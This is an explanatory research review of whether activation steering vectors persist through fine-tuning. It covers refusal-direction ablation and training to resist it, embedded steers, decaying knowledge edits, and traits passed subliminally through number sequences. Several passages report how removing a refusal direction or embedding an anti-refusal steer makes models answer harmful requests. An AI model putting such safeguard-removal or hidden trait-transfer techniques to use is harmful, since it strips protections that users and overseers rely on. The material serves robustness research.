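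where E is an average over examples and p = 0.5. The last term keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. Since the direction can move as the weights change, they recompute it every four steps. They describe the removal as a projection, though their pseudocode subtracts the difference of means, which would be ordinary steering with a strength of −1.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered. "Refusal training" is a control that used the same requests and refusals but never removed the direction.

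| Model | Original, direction intact | Original, removed | Refusal training, removed | New method, intact | New method, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 5.8 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7 | 92.8 | 44.2 | 5.2 | 18.8 |

Removing the direction raised the percentage by 43 to 64 points before training, but by only 3 to 15 points afterwards. The control shows that extra practice at refusing explains little of this difference for Llama and Mistral, but more for Gemma. One pass through about 10,000 examples with LoRA was enough. MMLU changed by less than a point, and MT-Bench fell by 0.07 to 0.26 points out of 10, although both tests left the direction intact.

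Removing the direction still changed how the trained Llama model wrote. Both the original and the trained model gave a standard refusal with the direction intact, but once it was removed, the trained model sometimes opened in a chatty, compliant tone before declining. Training had kept the model refusing but had not restored its usual wording, so training can cancel one effect of a steer and leave another.

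If the removal was a projection, the model also can't have refused by writing the missing direction back. Yu and colleagues removed the direction at every layer in roughly the last three quarters of the network, which would have deleted it again each time. The model must have learned to refuse some other way. Recovery training could cancel a steer in the same way, so that the vector is still fully present in the activations but no longer matters to the output.

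This training rewarded the behaviour that the steer suppresses, so the behaviour predictably came back. Recovery training need not reward the suppressed behaviour, but it can do so unintentionally. If a steer makes a model blunt and the recovery text is polite, every example rewards politeness under the steer.

### How much exposure cancellation takes

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed a fixed refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. They also trained the model to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. They then removed two directions from the trained model, the one found in the original model and a new one computed from the trained model. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B at different removal probabilities. They draw separately for the layer and the token, so a setting of 0.5 removes the direction at a given layer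 and token a quarter of the time.

| Removal probability in training | Harmful requests answered, original direction removed | Harmful requests answered, new direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At 0.3, removing the original direction had lost most of its effect, but removing the new one still made the model comply. Training had moved the refusal mechanism but had not yet made it robust. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern even at 0.5, answering none of the harmful requests with the original direction removed and 36.9% with the new one removed. Recovery training could similarly leave a model unresponsive to the original steering vector but still responsive to a new one.

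More exposure also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The method lowered general quality too, with Llama 3's MT-Bench score falling from 6.89 to 5.94. The same training without any removal gave a score of 6.28, so refusal training accounts for much of the drop.

The size of the 2024 result is less certain than the effect. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as the 2024 method does, removing a new direction still made the model answer 75.8% of harmful requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left the 2024 method out of their comparisons because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. But both teams found that their own training made models much harder to steer away from refusing.

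Coalson and Hong repeated the process for ten rounds to defend against more than one direction. In each round, they found a direction whose removal stops refusal, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. On harmless requests, they left the activations unchanged and used KL divergence to keep the model close to the original.

After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%. With a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round, the share rose to 97% in the same test. The variant had also learned several directions that affect refusal, but they didn't work independently. A newly optimised direction still made the model trained with the full method answer 17% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the original model.

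The last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had begun to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms that no single direction captures. Removing even many directions could therefore fail to preserve a steer if the training text keeps reinforcing the behaviour the steer is meant to suppress.

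## Ordinary fine-tuning after a steer has been written into the weights

In the experiments so far, researchers could turn the steer on and off, and most chose their training text with the steer in mind. Someone who releases a model with an embedded steer has no such control, because other people will fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Glass and colleagues tested whether two embedded steers survive fine-tuning that is not meant to protect or remove the steered behaviour.

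Glass and colleagues used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and two steers, one that made answers briefer and one that made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They then trained each steered model separately in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 262,144 examples in OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers to prompts from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, and a reward model scored them. Both kinds of training updated all the weights, which the researchers expected to weaken a steer more than LoRA would.

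### How much of the brevity survived

The brevity steer amplified a direction by a different amount at each layer. Glass and colleagues used an automatic search to look for settings that shortened answers but barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Of the settings that cut length by more than 35%, they chose the one with the lowest KL divergence from the original model.

They measured brevity on 300 requests such as "Explain the stock market", each followed by an instruction to give a very brief summary. The instruction matters because amplification only strengthens what is already in the activations. The test therefore measures how brief the model is when asked to be, and a model that passes might still be long-winded without the instruction.

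The preservation ratio P is the share of the steer's effect that remains after fine-tuning. With L as the mean answer length,

P = (L original − L fine-tuned) / (L original − L steered)

A P of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means answers returned to their length before steering. Values above 1 mean answers became shorter than steering had made them. The table gives lengths in tokens.

| Model | Original | Steered | Then supervised | P, supervised | Then reinforcement | P, reinforcement |
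|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, steering shortened answers from 169.8 to 85.1 tokens, a drop of 84.7. After supervised fine-tuning, answers were 70.2 tokens long, 99.6 fewer than the original model's, so P is 99.6/84.7, or 1.18.

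The three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen kept less than a third and SOLAR kept none, so the supervised mean of 0.73 isn't typical of any of the five. Qwen's loss is small in absolute terms, because its original answers averaged only 31 tokens and fine-tuning added back about 10. Fine-tuning lengthened SOLAR's answers by 56 tokens, a much larger loss.

Most of the steer survived reinforcement learning. The steered models' answers were 44% shorter than those of unsteered controls before training and 38% shorter after it. The mean P of 1.03, which would mean the whole steer survived, is probably a little too high. P compares the trained model with the untrained original, and the same training also shortened the controls' answers, from 107.8 tokens to 95.9 on average.

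There is no such control for supervised fine-tuning of the brevity-steered models. Two Llama models gave even shorter answers after training, which could mean that training strengthened the steer or just that training on OpenOrca shortens answers. SOLAR's answers returned to their original length, but this may not mean that training removed the steer, because the same training might lengthen SOLAR's answers even without one.

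The formula used earlier for preventative steering predicts that long enough training brings a trait to the level in the training text, wherever the model started. The five models here trained on the same examples, yet they ended with answers of 27 to 128 tokens. Perhaps few of the examples asked for a very brief summary, so training would have done little to make the answers longer or shorter.

### The refusal steer lost more

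For the second steer, Glass and colleagues counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused, as judged by another language model. P is calculated the same way, with refusal rates instead of lengths.

| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then supervised | No steer, then supervised | P, supervised | P, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 99% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
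| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 99% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 96% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 98% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 79% | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 94% | 0.31 | 0.98 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the steered models' refusal rate by 55 percentage points on average. The rate rose by only 4 points in the models without a steer, so most of the change comes from training undoing the steer. Some of the steer seems to have survived in SOLAR, although its P is about zero. SOLAR's refusal rate rose by 19 points even without a steer, and the steered version ended 17 points below that control.

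Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two steers to the training text. They estimate that about 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, or roughly 260 of the examples they used, while little in the data counteracts brevity. If they are right, a small amount of contrary text can undo most of a steer, and text for recovery training would need very careful filtering. But they did not vary the number of refusals, and the obvious test would be a run without any. SOLAR also lost its brevity without much text to counteract it, so the training text can't be the whole explanation unless this training lengthens SOLAR's answers regardless of the steer.

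The difference between the two tables doesn't establish that reinforcement learning weakens a steer less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the two kinds of training used different data and settings. Reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps, compared with 1,024 for supervised fine-tuning, and at a tenth of the learning rate. It also never showed the models a written refusal. When a model learns from its own answers and almost never refuses, it produces few refusals for the reward model to reinforce.

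### Fine-tuning left the edit almost intact

The simplest way for fine-tuning to bring back a behaviour would be to return the edited matrices to their old values. Glass and colleagues checked this with a second measure, the vector recovery ratio:

ρ = (‖dᵀW fine-tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW steered‖) / (‖dᵀW original‖ − ‖dᵀW steered‖)

The norm ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly the matrix W writes along the steering direction d. Suppose it is 10 in the original model and amplification raises it to 15. If fine-tuning then lowers it to 14.9, ρ is (14.9 − 15)/(10 − 15), or 0.02. A ρ of 1 would mean the matrix writes along d as strongly as it did before the edit.

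Over all 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. A related whole-matrix measure, the fraction of the edit that the fine-tuning update cancelled, averaged 0.09% and was at most 0.79%. That maximum came from SOLAR with the refusal steer and supervised fine-tuning, which was also the run where the steered behaviour disappeared most completely. Across the runs, though, ρ did not correlate significantly with the loss of the steered behaviour (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

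With only 20 runs, that correlation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, so it is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The sizes are more convincing, because supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the refusal steer's effect on behaviour while the average ρ in those runs was 0.01.

Fine-tuning changed all the weights very little, which makes a low ρ less surprising. Along the steering direction, the update was on average 1.2% as large as the original weights, compared with about 0.55% along random directions. In the example above, 1.2% of 10 is 0.12, so even an update that worked entirely against the edit could have removed only 0.12 of the added 5, or 2.4%. Most of the update pointed in other directions. In the six runs where Glass and colleagues could compare them exactly, the cosine between the update and the original weights along d was 0.071, where 1 would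 mean that the update was purely restoring those weights.

An edit this large will therefore nearly always remain in the weights after ordinary fine-tuning, even if the steered behaviour is gone. A developer can learn almost nothing about whether the steer still works by checking the weights for the edit.

### How a behaviour can return while the edit stays

Suppose an edit doubles the residual stream's component along a brevity direction from 1 to 2, and a later layer shortens answers in proportion to that component. If training halves the later layer's response, answers return to their old length, even though the edited matrix hasn't changed and ρ is zero. If the edit instead suppresses a behaviour, training could cause later layers to produce that behaviour from some other direction.

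Either change would be cancellation, because the steer is still in the weights but no longer has its effect. Glass and colleagues didn't determine which one happened. They measured only the edited matrices, which write to the residual stream, and not those attention uses to read from it.

Applying the steer a second time would help distinguish these possibilities. If later layers have stopped responding to the direction, or the behaviour now comes from elsewhere, steering again should have little effect. If those layers still respond and training has only added an opposing push, it should work again. Glass and colleagues expect that the original direction no longer controls a behaviour that has returned, as happens when researchers train a model to resist a steer, but they didn't test this.

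The nearest evidence comes from *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Its method takes the refusal direction from the original Llama 2 7B Chat and writes it into a copy fine-tuned on medical data, to make the copy safer. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31 to 4, so a direction found before fine-tuning can still work afterwards. But the medical training started from an unsteered model, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning would undo a steer already in the weights.

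### Why these runs don't test a repair

Recovery training needs damage to repair, and Glass and colleagues chose their edits to do as little damage as possible. In early tests they amplified the brevity direction equally at every layer, but dropped this version because it produced degenerate text. Fine-tuning that version on OpenOrca would have shown whether the text recovered and, if so, whether the answers were still short.

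They also didn't score coherence at any stage. Length doesn't show whether an answer is concise or breaks off halfway, so even a P of 1.18 doesn't establish that the short answers were good.

The Llama results are still mildly encouraging. Those models kept all of the steer's effect on length through 1,024 steps of full fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, with the steer active throughout, so training doesn't automatically cancel a steer. A steer strong enough to damage the text is a harder case, because weakening it would lower the training loss even on text unrelated to the trait.

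When developers control how the model runs, Glass and colleagues prefer adding the steering vector at inference time to writing it into the weights, because developers can then compute a new vector after fine-tuning. This avoids the problem of an old steer wearing off, but the fine-tuned model would still have to write well with the new vector added.

### Edited facts also fade

Researchers have tested many more combinations of edits and training in work on knowledge editing. A knowledge edit changes a few weight matrices so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question, for example that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English instead of French. Like an embedded steer, the edit is stored in the weights, and researchers can test it again after further training. The analogy is loose because a fact is relevant to only a few prompts, while a style is relevant to nearly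 all of them.

In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) edited 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts at a time with two methods. MEMIT inserts many facts at once by adjusting several layers. AlphaEdit does the same but restricts the adjustment so that it disturbs other facts less. They then trained the edited models on 170,000 common-sense questions, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, a LoRA variant that treats the size and direction of the weights separately.

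On zsRE, a set of factual questions, AlphaEdit's edits lost roughly 40% of their success rate on average after fine-tuning, while MEMIT's lost about 25%. The gap depended heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. In GPT-2 XL with 1,000 edited facts, full fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's success rate from 93% to 25% but raised MEMIT's from 78% to 81%. LoRA reduced both by similar proportions, AlphaEdit's to 55% and MEMIT's to 44%.

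The table shows the average share of the success rate lost on zsRE under each kind of training.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA and DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 4.5% | 19% to 24% |
| GPT-2 XL | 35.4% | 42% to 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.4% | 20% to 26% |
| Mean | 38.1% | about 29% each |

LoRA removed more edits than full fine-tuning on two of the three models. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the means that full fine-tuning removes markedly more, but that difference comes entirely from the third model, Llama 2.

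Full fine-tuning also seems to have damaged Llama 2 in general. On a second dataset, CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The fully fine-tuned Llama 2 did so 47% to 49% of the time, regardless of the editing method or the number of facts edited, and 45% of the time without any edits. These rates are all close to chance. The model also averaged only 55% on the tasks it had trained on, compared with 80% after LoRA.

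On GPT-J, by contrast, full fine-tuning reached 37% on the training tasks and LoRA reached 64%, so full fine-tuning may have left more edits intact because the model learned less. It is therefore unclear whether full fine-tuning is the harshest test of a steer, as Glass and colleagues assumed. A fair comparison would train both versions until they performed equally well on the new task.

Edits also tended to make later training less effective. In 122 of 144 comparisons, an edited model did worse on the common-sense tasks after fine-tuning than an unedited model given the same training. In the worst case, a Llama 2 model with AlphaEdit edits averaged 36% after LoRA, compared with 80% for the unedited model. A model damaged by a strong embedded steer might likewise be harder to train, and recovery training would then need more data than the same training on an undamaged model.

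### Losing an edit without any contrary text

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, controlled the training more tightly. They took 50 facts that a model stated confidently and replaced each with a false one. For comparison, they tracked 100 other facts that the model already knew. They removed any fine-tuning text that shared key words with either set, so that nothing in the training data contradicted the edits. They also stopped all runs on the same task at the same validation threshold.

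The table shows how many facts Llama 3 8B still gave correctly, or in the edited version, after training on 100,000 instructions and answers.

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Model's own facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, a targeted change to one layer | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN, changes computed by a second network | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's edits look as durable as the model's own facts, but the two groups declined at different times. The model's own facts fell from 100% to about 80% when the researchers made the edit, then barely changed during fine-tuning. The edited facts started at 100% and lost 18 points during fine-tuning.

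Edits can therefore fade even when the training text doesn't contradict them. Glass and colleagues may be right that opposing text weakens a steer faster, but removing it wouldn't guarantee that the steer survives. The format of the text can matter too. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived best when the fine-tuning data was short factual statements like the edits themselves, and survived poorly when it was ordinary web text.

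An edit can have a strong effect at first and still not last. Just after GPT-2 XL was edited with ROME, the new answers had an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the model's own facts, yet the edited facts faded much faster. Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns its own facts from many different phrasings and spreads them over many layers, whereas an edit usually depends on one phrasing and a few layers. A steering vector comes from a range of examples, which might help it last, but like an edit, it enters the model at particular layers.

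When an edit fades, the old answer usually doesn't come back. GPT-2 XL originally completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft". After an edit it gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992, and after two passes through the fine-tuning data its top choices were Intel, Nokia and Google. Cheng and colleagues saw similar cases. In one, the edit changed the model's answer for a man's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. When a steered trait fades, the original behaviour might not return either. A score for the trait would show only that it had weakened, so someone would need to read the replies to see what had replaced it.

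### Choosing which layers to train

Leaving the edited layers untrained might protect an edit. Wen and Zhang tried this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When they edited the first layer and trained only the layers after the fortieth, the edited facts survived as well as the model's own facts. In another test, they edited layer 10 and trained only five consecutive layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five layers were centred on layer 10, and survival improved as the trained layers moved further away.

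Training fewer layers took more passes to reach the same stopping point, so these edits didn't survive merely because training stopped early. Restricting the layers also makes training slower and limits what the model can learn.

Cheng and colleagues got the opposite result with edits spread over several layers. The table gives the success rate of the edits in two of their tests.

| Layers trained | 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, CounterFact | 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, zsRE |
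|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% |
| All | 91% | 90% |
| Only the edited layers | 58% | 96% |
| Only the other layers | 60% | 86% |

In both tests, training only the unedited layers did more harm than training every layer. This may be because some of the unedited layers come before the edit. Training them changes the activations that reach the edited layers, so an edit that responds to a particular pattern may no longer be triggered. In Wen and Zhang's most successful runs, every trained layer came long after the edit. The studies also differ in the number of edits and the training method, so this explanation is only a guess.

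For a steered model, the layers after the steer are the natural place to repair the text, but they are also where the model could learn to ignore the steer, as in the brevity example above. Freezing the layers that contain an embedded steer protects the edit, which fine-tuning hardly changes anyway, but doesn't stop later layers from weakening its effect. Training only the last few layers might better preserve the trait if the middle layers have already turned it into a choice of words, but those last layers might come too late to repair the sentences. Testing both methods on a steer strong enough to damage the text would show how much fluency each recovers and how much of the trait each loses.

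## Training a model on text produced under the steer

Fine-tuning on ordinary text can weaken a steer that is already in the weights, but fine-tuning on a steered model's text can add one. This suggests another repair, which is to generate replies with the vector on, discard the incoherent ones, and train a fresh copy of the model on the rest without the vector. The copy has no vector to cancel, and it trains on coherent text with the trait. The steer could still be lost if the text doesn't show the trait, or if the discarded replies are the ones that show it most strongly.

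### Number sequences that carry a steer

Blank and colleagues try to explain subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text. In the best-known example, a model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model, the student, comes to prefer owls after training on those lists. They argue that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns this vector from the numbers.

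To test this with actual vectors, they steered Qwen2.5 7B while it wrote 100,000 number sequences, adding the vector at one layer and only to the prompt tokens. Five of the vectors produced a clear trait in ordinary replies: happiness, pirate talk, Shakespearean English, nature and conciseness. Two more, for baby talk and Gen Z slang, worked less than 20% of the time, and others were random directions. For each vector, they trained a student on the numbers using rank-8 LoRA, without adding the vector.

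They measured how far training had moved the student along the teacher's vector v:

alignment = cos(v, mean of (h in the student − h in the original model))

Alignment passed 0.5 within 1,000 training steps for every vector, including the random ones. In a parallel experiment that gave the teachers instructions instead of vectors, students trained on ordinary numbers stayed near 0.1. At 0.5, a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the vector, so training also moved the activations in other directions. Alignment here is a cosine, so it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

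The students' behaviour changed only when the vector could also change the original model's behaviour directly. Students also learned the two weak vectors and the random ones, but acquired no trait from them. A direction can therefore be present in a model's activations and have little visible effect.

When the trait did transfer, it was sometimes strong. One student, trained on numbers generated by a teacher told to act as a pirate, introduced itself as a rum-swilling Captain Jack. Its short answers were fluent, though Blank and colleagues did not score coherence. In students that had learned to prefer cats, resetting the activations along the learned direction to their original values removed over half of the preference. This suggests that the direction caused much of the change, though perhaps not all.

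Filtering out references to the trait did not stop the preference for cats from transferring, even though a second language model flagged any numbers with a possible link to cats, such as 9 for nine lives. Transfer also occurred in similar tests with computer code and paraphrased instructions.

The teacher and student had to be copies of the same model. After training on the teacher's numbers, a Qwen2.5 7B student named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. Qwen2.5 models of other sizes trained on the same numbers changed by less than four points. A different model could presumably still learn to talk like a pirate from pirate prose, but not from numbers.

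### Full fine-tuning and other training methods

The effect was weaker when Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Alignment still exceeded 0.3 for every vector, but fewer replies showed the trait. The comparison is uneven, because full fine-tuning made three passes through the data, while LoRA made ten and used a learning rate ten times higher. Blank and colleagues also found that the trait transferred with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent.

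In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found that the steer transferred with full fine-tuning. It also transferred with plain gradient descent, after they searched for suitable settings. They used a different kind of vector, trained to make the model say a target word or phrase, and added it at nearly every layer. The weaker results under other training methods may therefore depend partly on the vector and the settings.

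Their students' activations shifted along the vector mainly at the layers where they had steered the teacher. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher instead, the student generally shifted the other way. They also froze the original model and trained a single new vector on the number sequences. Its cosine similarity with the teacher's vector ranged from 0.16 to 0.97 on Qwen, depending on the target. Behaviour changed less reliably. Phrases such as "AI is superior to humans" became more probable but stayed unlikely, and results for the same target varied between training runs.

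### Why training learns a direction so readily

The next-token loss on text from a steered model is lowest when the student predicts as the steered model does, and adding the same vector is a simple way to achieve this. Blank and colleagues tested this on numbers generated by a teacher model instructed to love cats. Adding the matching vector to the original model at one token position lowered the loss from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about 32% of the reduction from giving the model the instruction itself. They also found that the gradient on such text has a small but consistent component along the vector. Components that depend on the particular text presumably cancel out over many examples, while this one accumulates.

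LoRA can easily represent such a change. Wang and colleagues found that their LoRA additions nearly always lay along a single line. When they used that direction as an ordinary steering vector in the original model, it reproduced part of the fine-tuning's effect. Steering vectors they trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on every task except one with a hidden trigger, where both methods did poorly.

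Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained only a rank-1 LoRA on one layer. They tested whether models trained to have a habit, such as writing insecure code, could describe that habit. For insecure code, the LoRA model described the habit in 85% of its answers, compared with 76% using the main direction extracted from the LoRA and 87% using a vector trained from scratch. These tests involve short answers about a single habit, so they don't show that one vector could capture everything a model learns from fluent prose.

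When Wang and colleagues repeated training on a task with different random seeds, the learned vectors often pointed in quite different directions. A student could therefore show the steered trait even if its alignment with the original vector was low.

A student that learned only the steering vector would behave like the steered model, including its poor fluency. To write better than its teacher, it also needs to learn from examples of fluent text with the trait. Number sequences can transfer the vector but don't provide such examples, so recovery data would need to include good prose.

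### What this implies for recovery data

Training on text from the steered model can strengthen the steer even when the text never mentions the trait. A recovery dataset for a pirate persona could therefore include the steered model's answers about code or mathematics, which might reinforce the persona even if they contain no pirate slang.

By the same reasoning, training a steered model on text from the unsteered model should pull it back towards its original behaviour. This should happen even with neutral text such as Python code, because the exact wording still reflects a model without the steer. This is an inference, because none of these experiments trained a steered model on neutral text from its unsteered copy. The students trained on ordinary numbers don't test it, since they started without a steer.

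Some results are consistent with this. The reversed shift that Morgulis and Hewitt found shows that training text can move a model in either direction. In preventative steering, training a model on its own text while the vector was on lowered some traits below their ordinary level. Glass and colleagues found that embedded steers faded more when training worked against the steered behaviour, though the training text contained visible examples of the opposite behaviour. An easy, direct test would be to embed a pirate steer, train the model on number sequences from the original model, and measure both the alignment and the pirate talk.

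### What a coherence filter removes

If stronger steering makes text worse, the replies that show the trait most may also be the least coherent. Let T be a reply's trait score, and let F be 1 if the reply passes the coherence filter and 0 if it fails. The average trait score of the replies that pass is

mean of T + Cov(T, F) / P(F = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative if replies with more of the trait fail more often. Suppose half the replies score 90 for the trait and pass 20% of the time, while the other half score 50 and pass 80% of the time. The average is 70 before filtering and 58 after it. A student that learned perfectly from the filtered text would still have lost part of the trait, although nothing in training cancelled the steer.

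None of these studies compares trait scores before and after a coherence filter. The closest evidence comes from the sea-story installation described earlier. In one set of runs, rejecting degenerate passages made the storminess follow its target less closely. That filter ran during generation, and nobody trained a model on the resulting text.

The number experiments limit the damage by capping the steering strength. Morgulis and Hewitt used the largest strength at which the teacher still did the task, then kept only lists of 10 to 40 three-digit numbers with a single type of separator. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses the same rule to choose the strength. Both studies therefore avoid the strengths at which a repair would be most useful. Their filters also checked only the format, so we can infer little from them about what a coherence judge would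 reject.

Researchers could select replies for recovery training by a minimum trait score as well as a minimum coherence score. Fewer replies would pass both tests, so they would need to sample more. At steering strengths where no reply passes both, the steered model can't produce its own training data.

### Reinforcement learning over several strengths

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use reinforcement learning to select among steered answers instead of a fixed filter. Their method, vector-steered policy optimisation, has the model answer each question at several strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. They scale the vector so that a strength of 1 would move an answer roughly to the end of the observed range for the trait. With r₀ as the score for a correct answer, α as the strength and w as the weight given to the trait, the reward is

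r = r₀ + wα

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others. In this invented example, a correct answer scores 1 and w is 1.

| Strength | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
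| −0.3 | No | −0.30 | −1.69 |
| −0.15 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 0 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | Yes | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.30 | −0.56 |

The model learns most from the answer at 0.15, the most strongly steered one that is still correct. But the reward depends on the steering strength rather than on how much of the trait the answer shows. If all five answers were wrong, the one at 0.3 would get an advantage of 1.41 even if it were nonsense. A KL penalty for moving away from a reference model should limit the harm, but adding a coherence score to the reward would make a repair safer.

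In the main experiments, Qwen3 4B was trained to explain its answers for either experts or beginners. The table gives the expertise level of the explanations, from 0 to 100, followed by the percentage of correct answers. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems.

| Audience and test | No training | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | The same, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with a judge scoring the trait | Vector-steered policy optimisation |
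|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, MMLU-Pro | 26.3 / 44.0 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 29.1 / 71.6 | 30.6 / 63.5 | 64.3 / 75.4 |
| Beginners, MMLU-Pro | 26.3 / 44.0 | 21.4 / 64.9 | 28.0 / 67.5 | 25.8 / 60.1 | 12.4 / 73.7 |
| Experts, MATH | 26.5 / 75.1 | 43.1 / 74.0 | 38.1 / 75.2 | 27.0 / 75.2 | 46.1 / 83.6 |
| Beginners, MATH | 26.5 / 75.1 | 22.4 / 73.9 | 24.8 / 77.0 | 24.3 / 73.7 | 19.9 / 84.5 |

The vector-steered method moved the explanations furthest in the intended direction and had the highest accuracy in all four rows. Much of the improvement on MMLU-Pro probably came from training on that kind of question, since other methods also raised accuracy by 16 points or more. On MATH, the method beat the others by at least seven points, so sampling at several strengths may have helped the model find better answers.

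Training also helped when prompts included a misleading claim, raising accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2%. In a test of brevity on MMLU-Pro, the method reached 60.8% accuracy with answers averaging 2,345 tokens, compared with 59.1% and 2,617 tokens for a reward that penalised length.

These results show that a model can learn a steered behaviour and become more accurate at the same time. They are weaker evidence about fluency, because Zhang and colleagues did not score coherence and the steers were mild. The table also omits results for the original model with the vector on, so it doesn't show how much of the steer's effect the training kept.

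Zhang and colleagues recommend small strengths because each round of training can push the model further. When they added the same vector to later versions of the model, the explanations became steadily more expert, so the vector still added to what the model had learned. This may avoid the filtering problem, because if each round needs only a mild steer, the model might reach a strong trait without learning from text that a strong steer has damaged. Testing this would require repeating the rounds until the trait was as strong as it is in the original model under a vector that ruins its text, then comparing the coherence of the trained model with that of the steered original.

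### Learning a steered model's predictions

Training can also use a steered model's predictions without using its text. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026), the student writes an answer without steering, then learns to match the next-token probabilities that a frozen, steered copy of the original model gives at every position in that answer. This method doesn't require sampling or filtering steered text, and it trains the student on the kind of text it will write when it runs without the steering vector.

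The steering vector for efficient reasoning came from contrasting attempts that reached the right answer within a token limit with all other attempts. Its length was 5% to 30% of the activation's. Average accuracy across four mathematics competitions rose for all five models, for example from 67.6% to 71.9% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector with a random, shuffled or reversed one at the same strength, the student's accuracy fell as training continued. The student can therefore learn the damage a steer does as well as its benefits. If a strong persona vector makes the teacher repeat itself, a student trained on its predictions would probably learn to repeat itself too. The method trains the steer into the student without repairing the damage, so it produces a fluent student only if the steered teacher already writes well.

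### Training the direction into the activations

An earlier method used neither steered text nor steered predictions. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, trained Llama 2 13B Chat so that its activations pointed more towards an honesty vector. The main loss was

0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

which is zero when the activation h points exactly along v. Ackerman applied it at layers 11 to 17, at one token just before the answer, and trained only some of the attention weights. A second, lower-weighted loss for choosing the correct answer kept the output from degenerating. The combined loss thus rewarded the steering direction directly while a separate term helped protect the output.

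On 20 morally ambiguous questions, one judge found the tuned model more honest than the original on 65% and less honest on 15%. For ordinary steering, the figures were 60% and 20%. For training on correct answers alone, both were 30%. On 41 open-ended questions, the tuned model did better than the steered one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tuned model's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to the original's.

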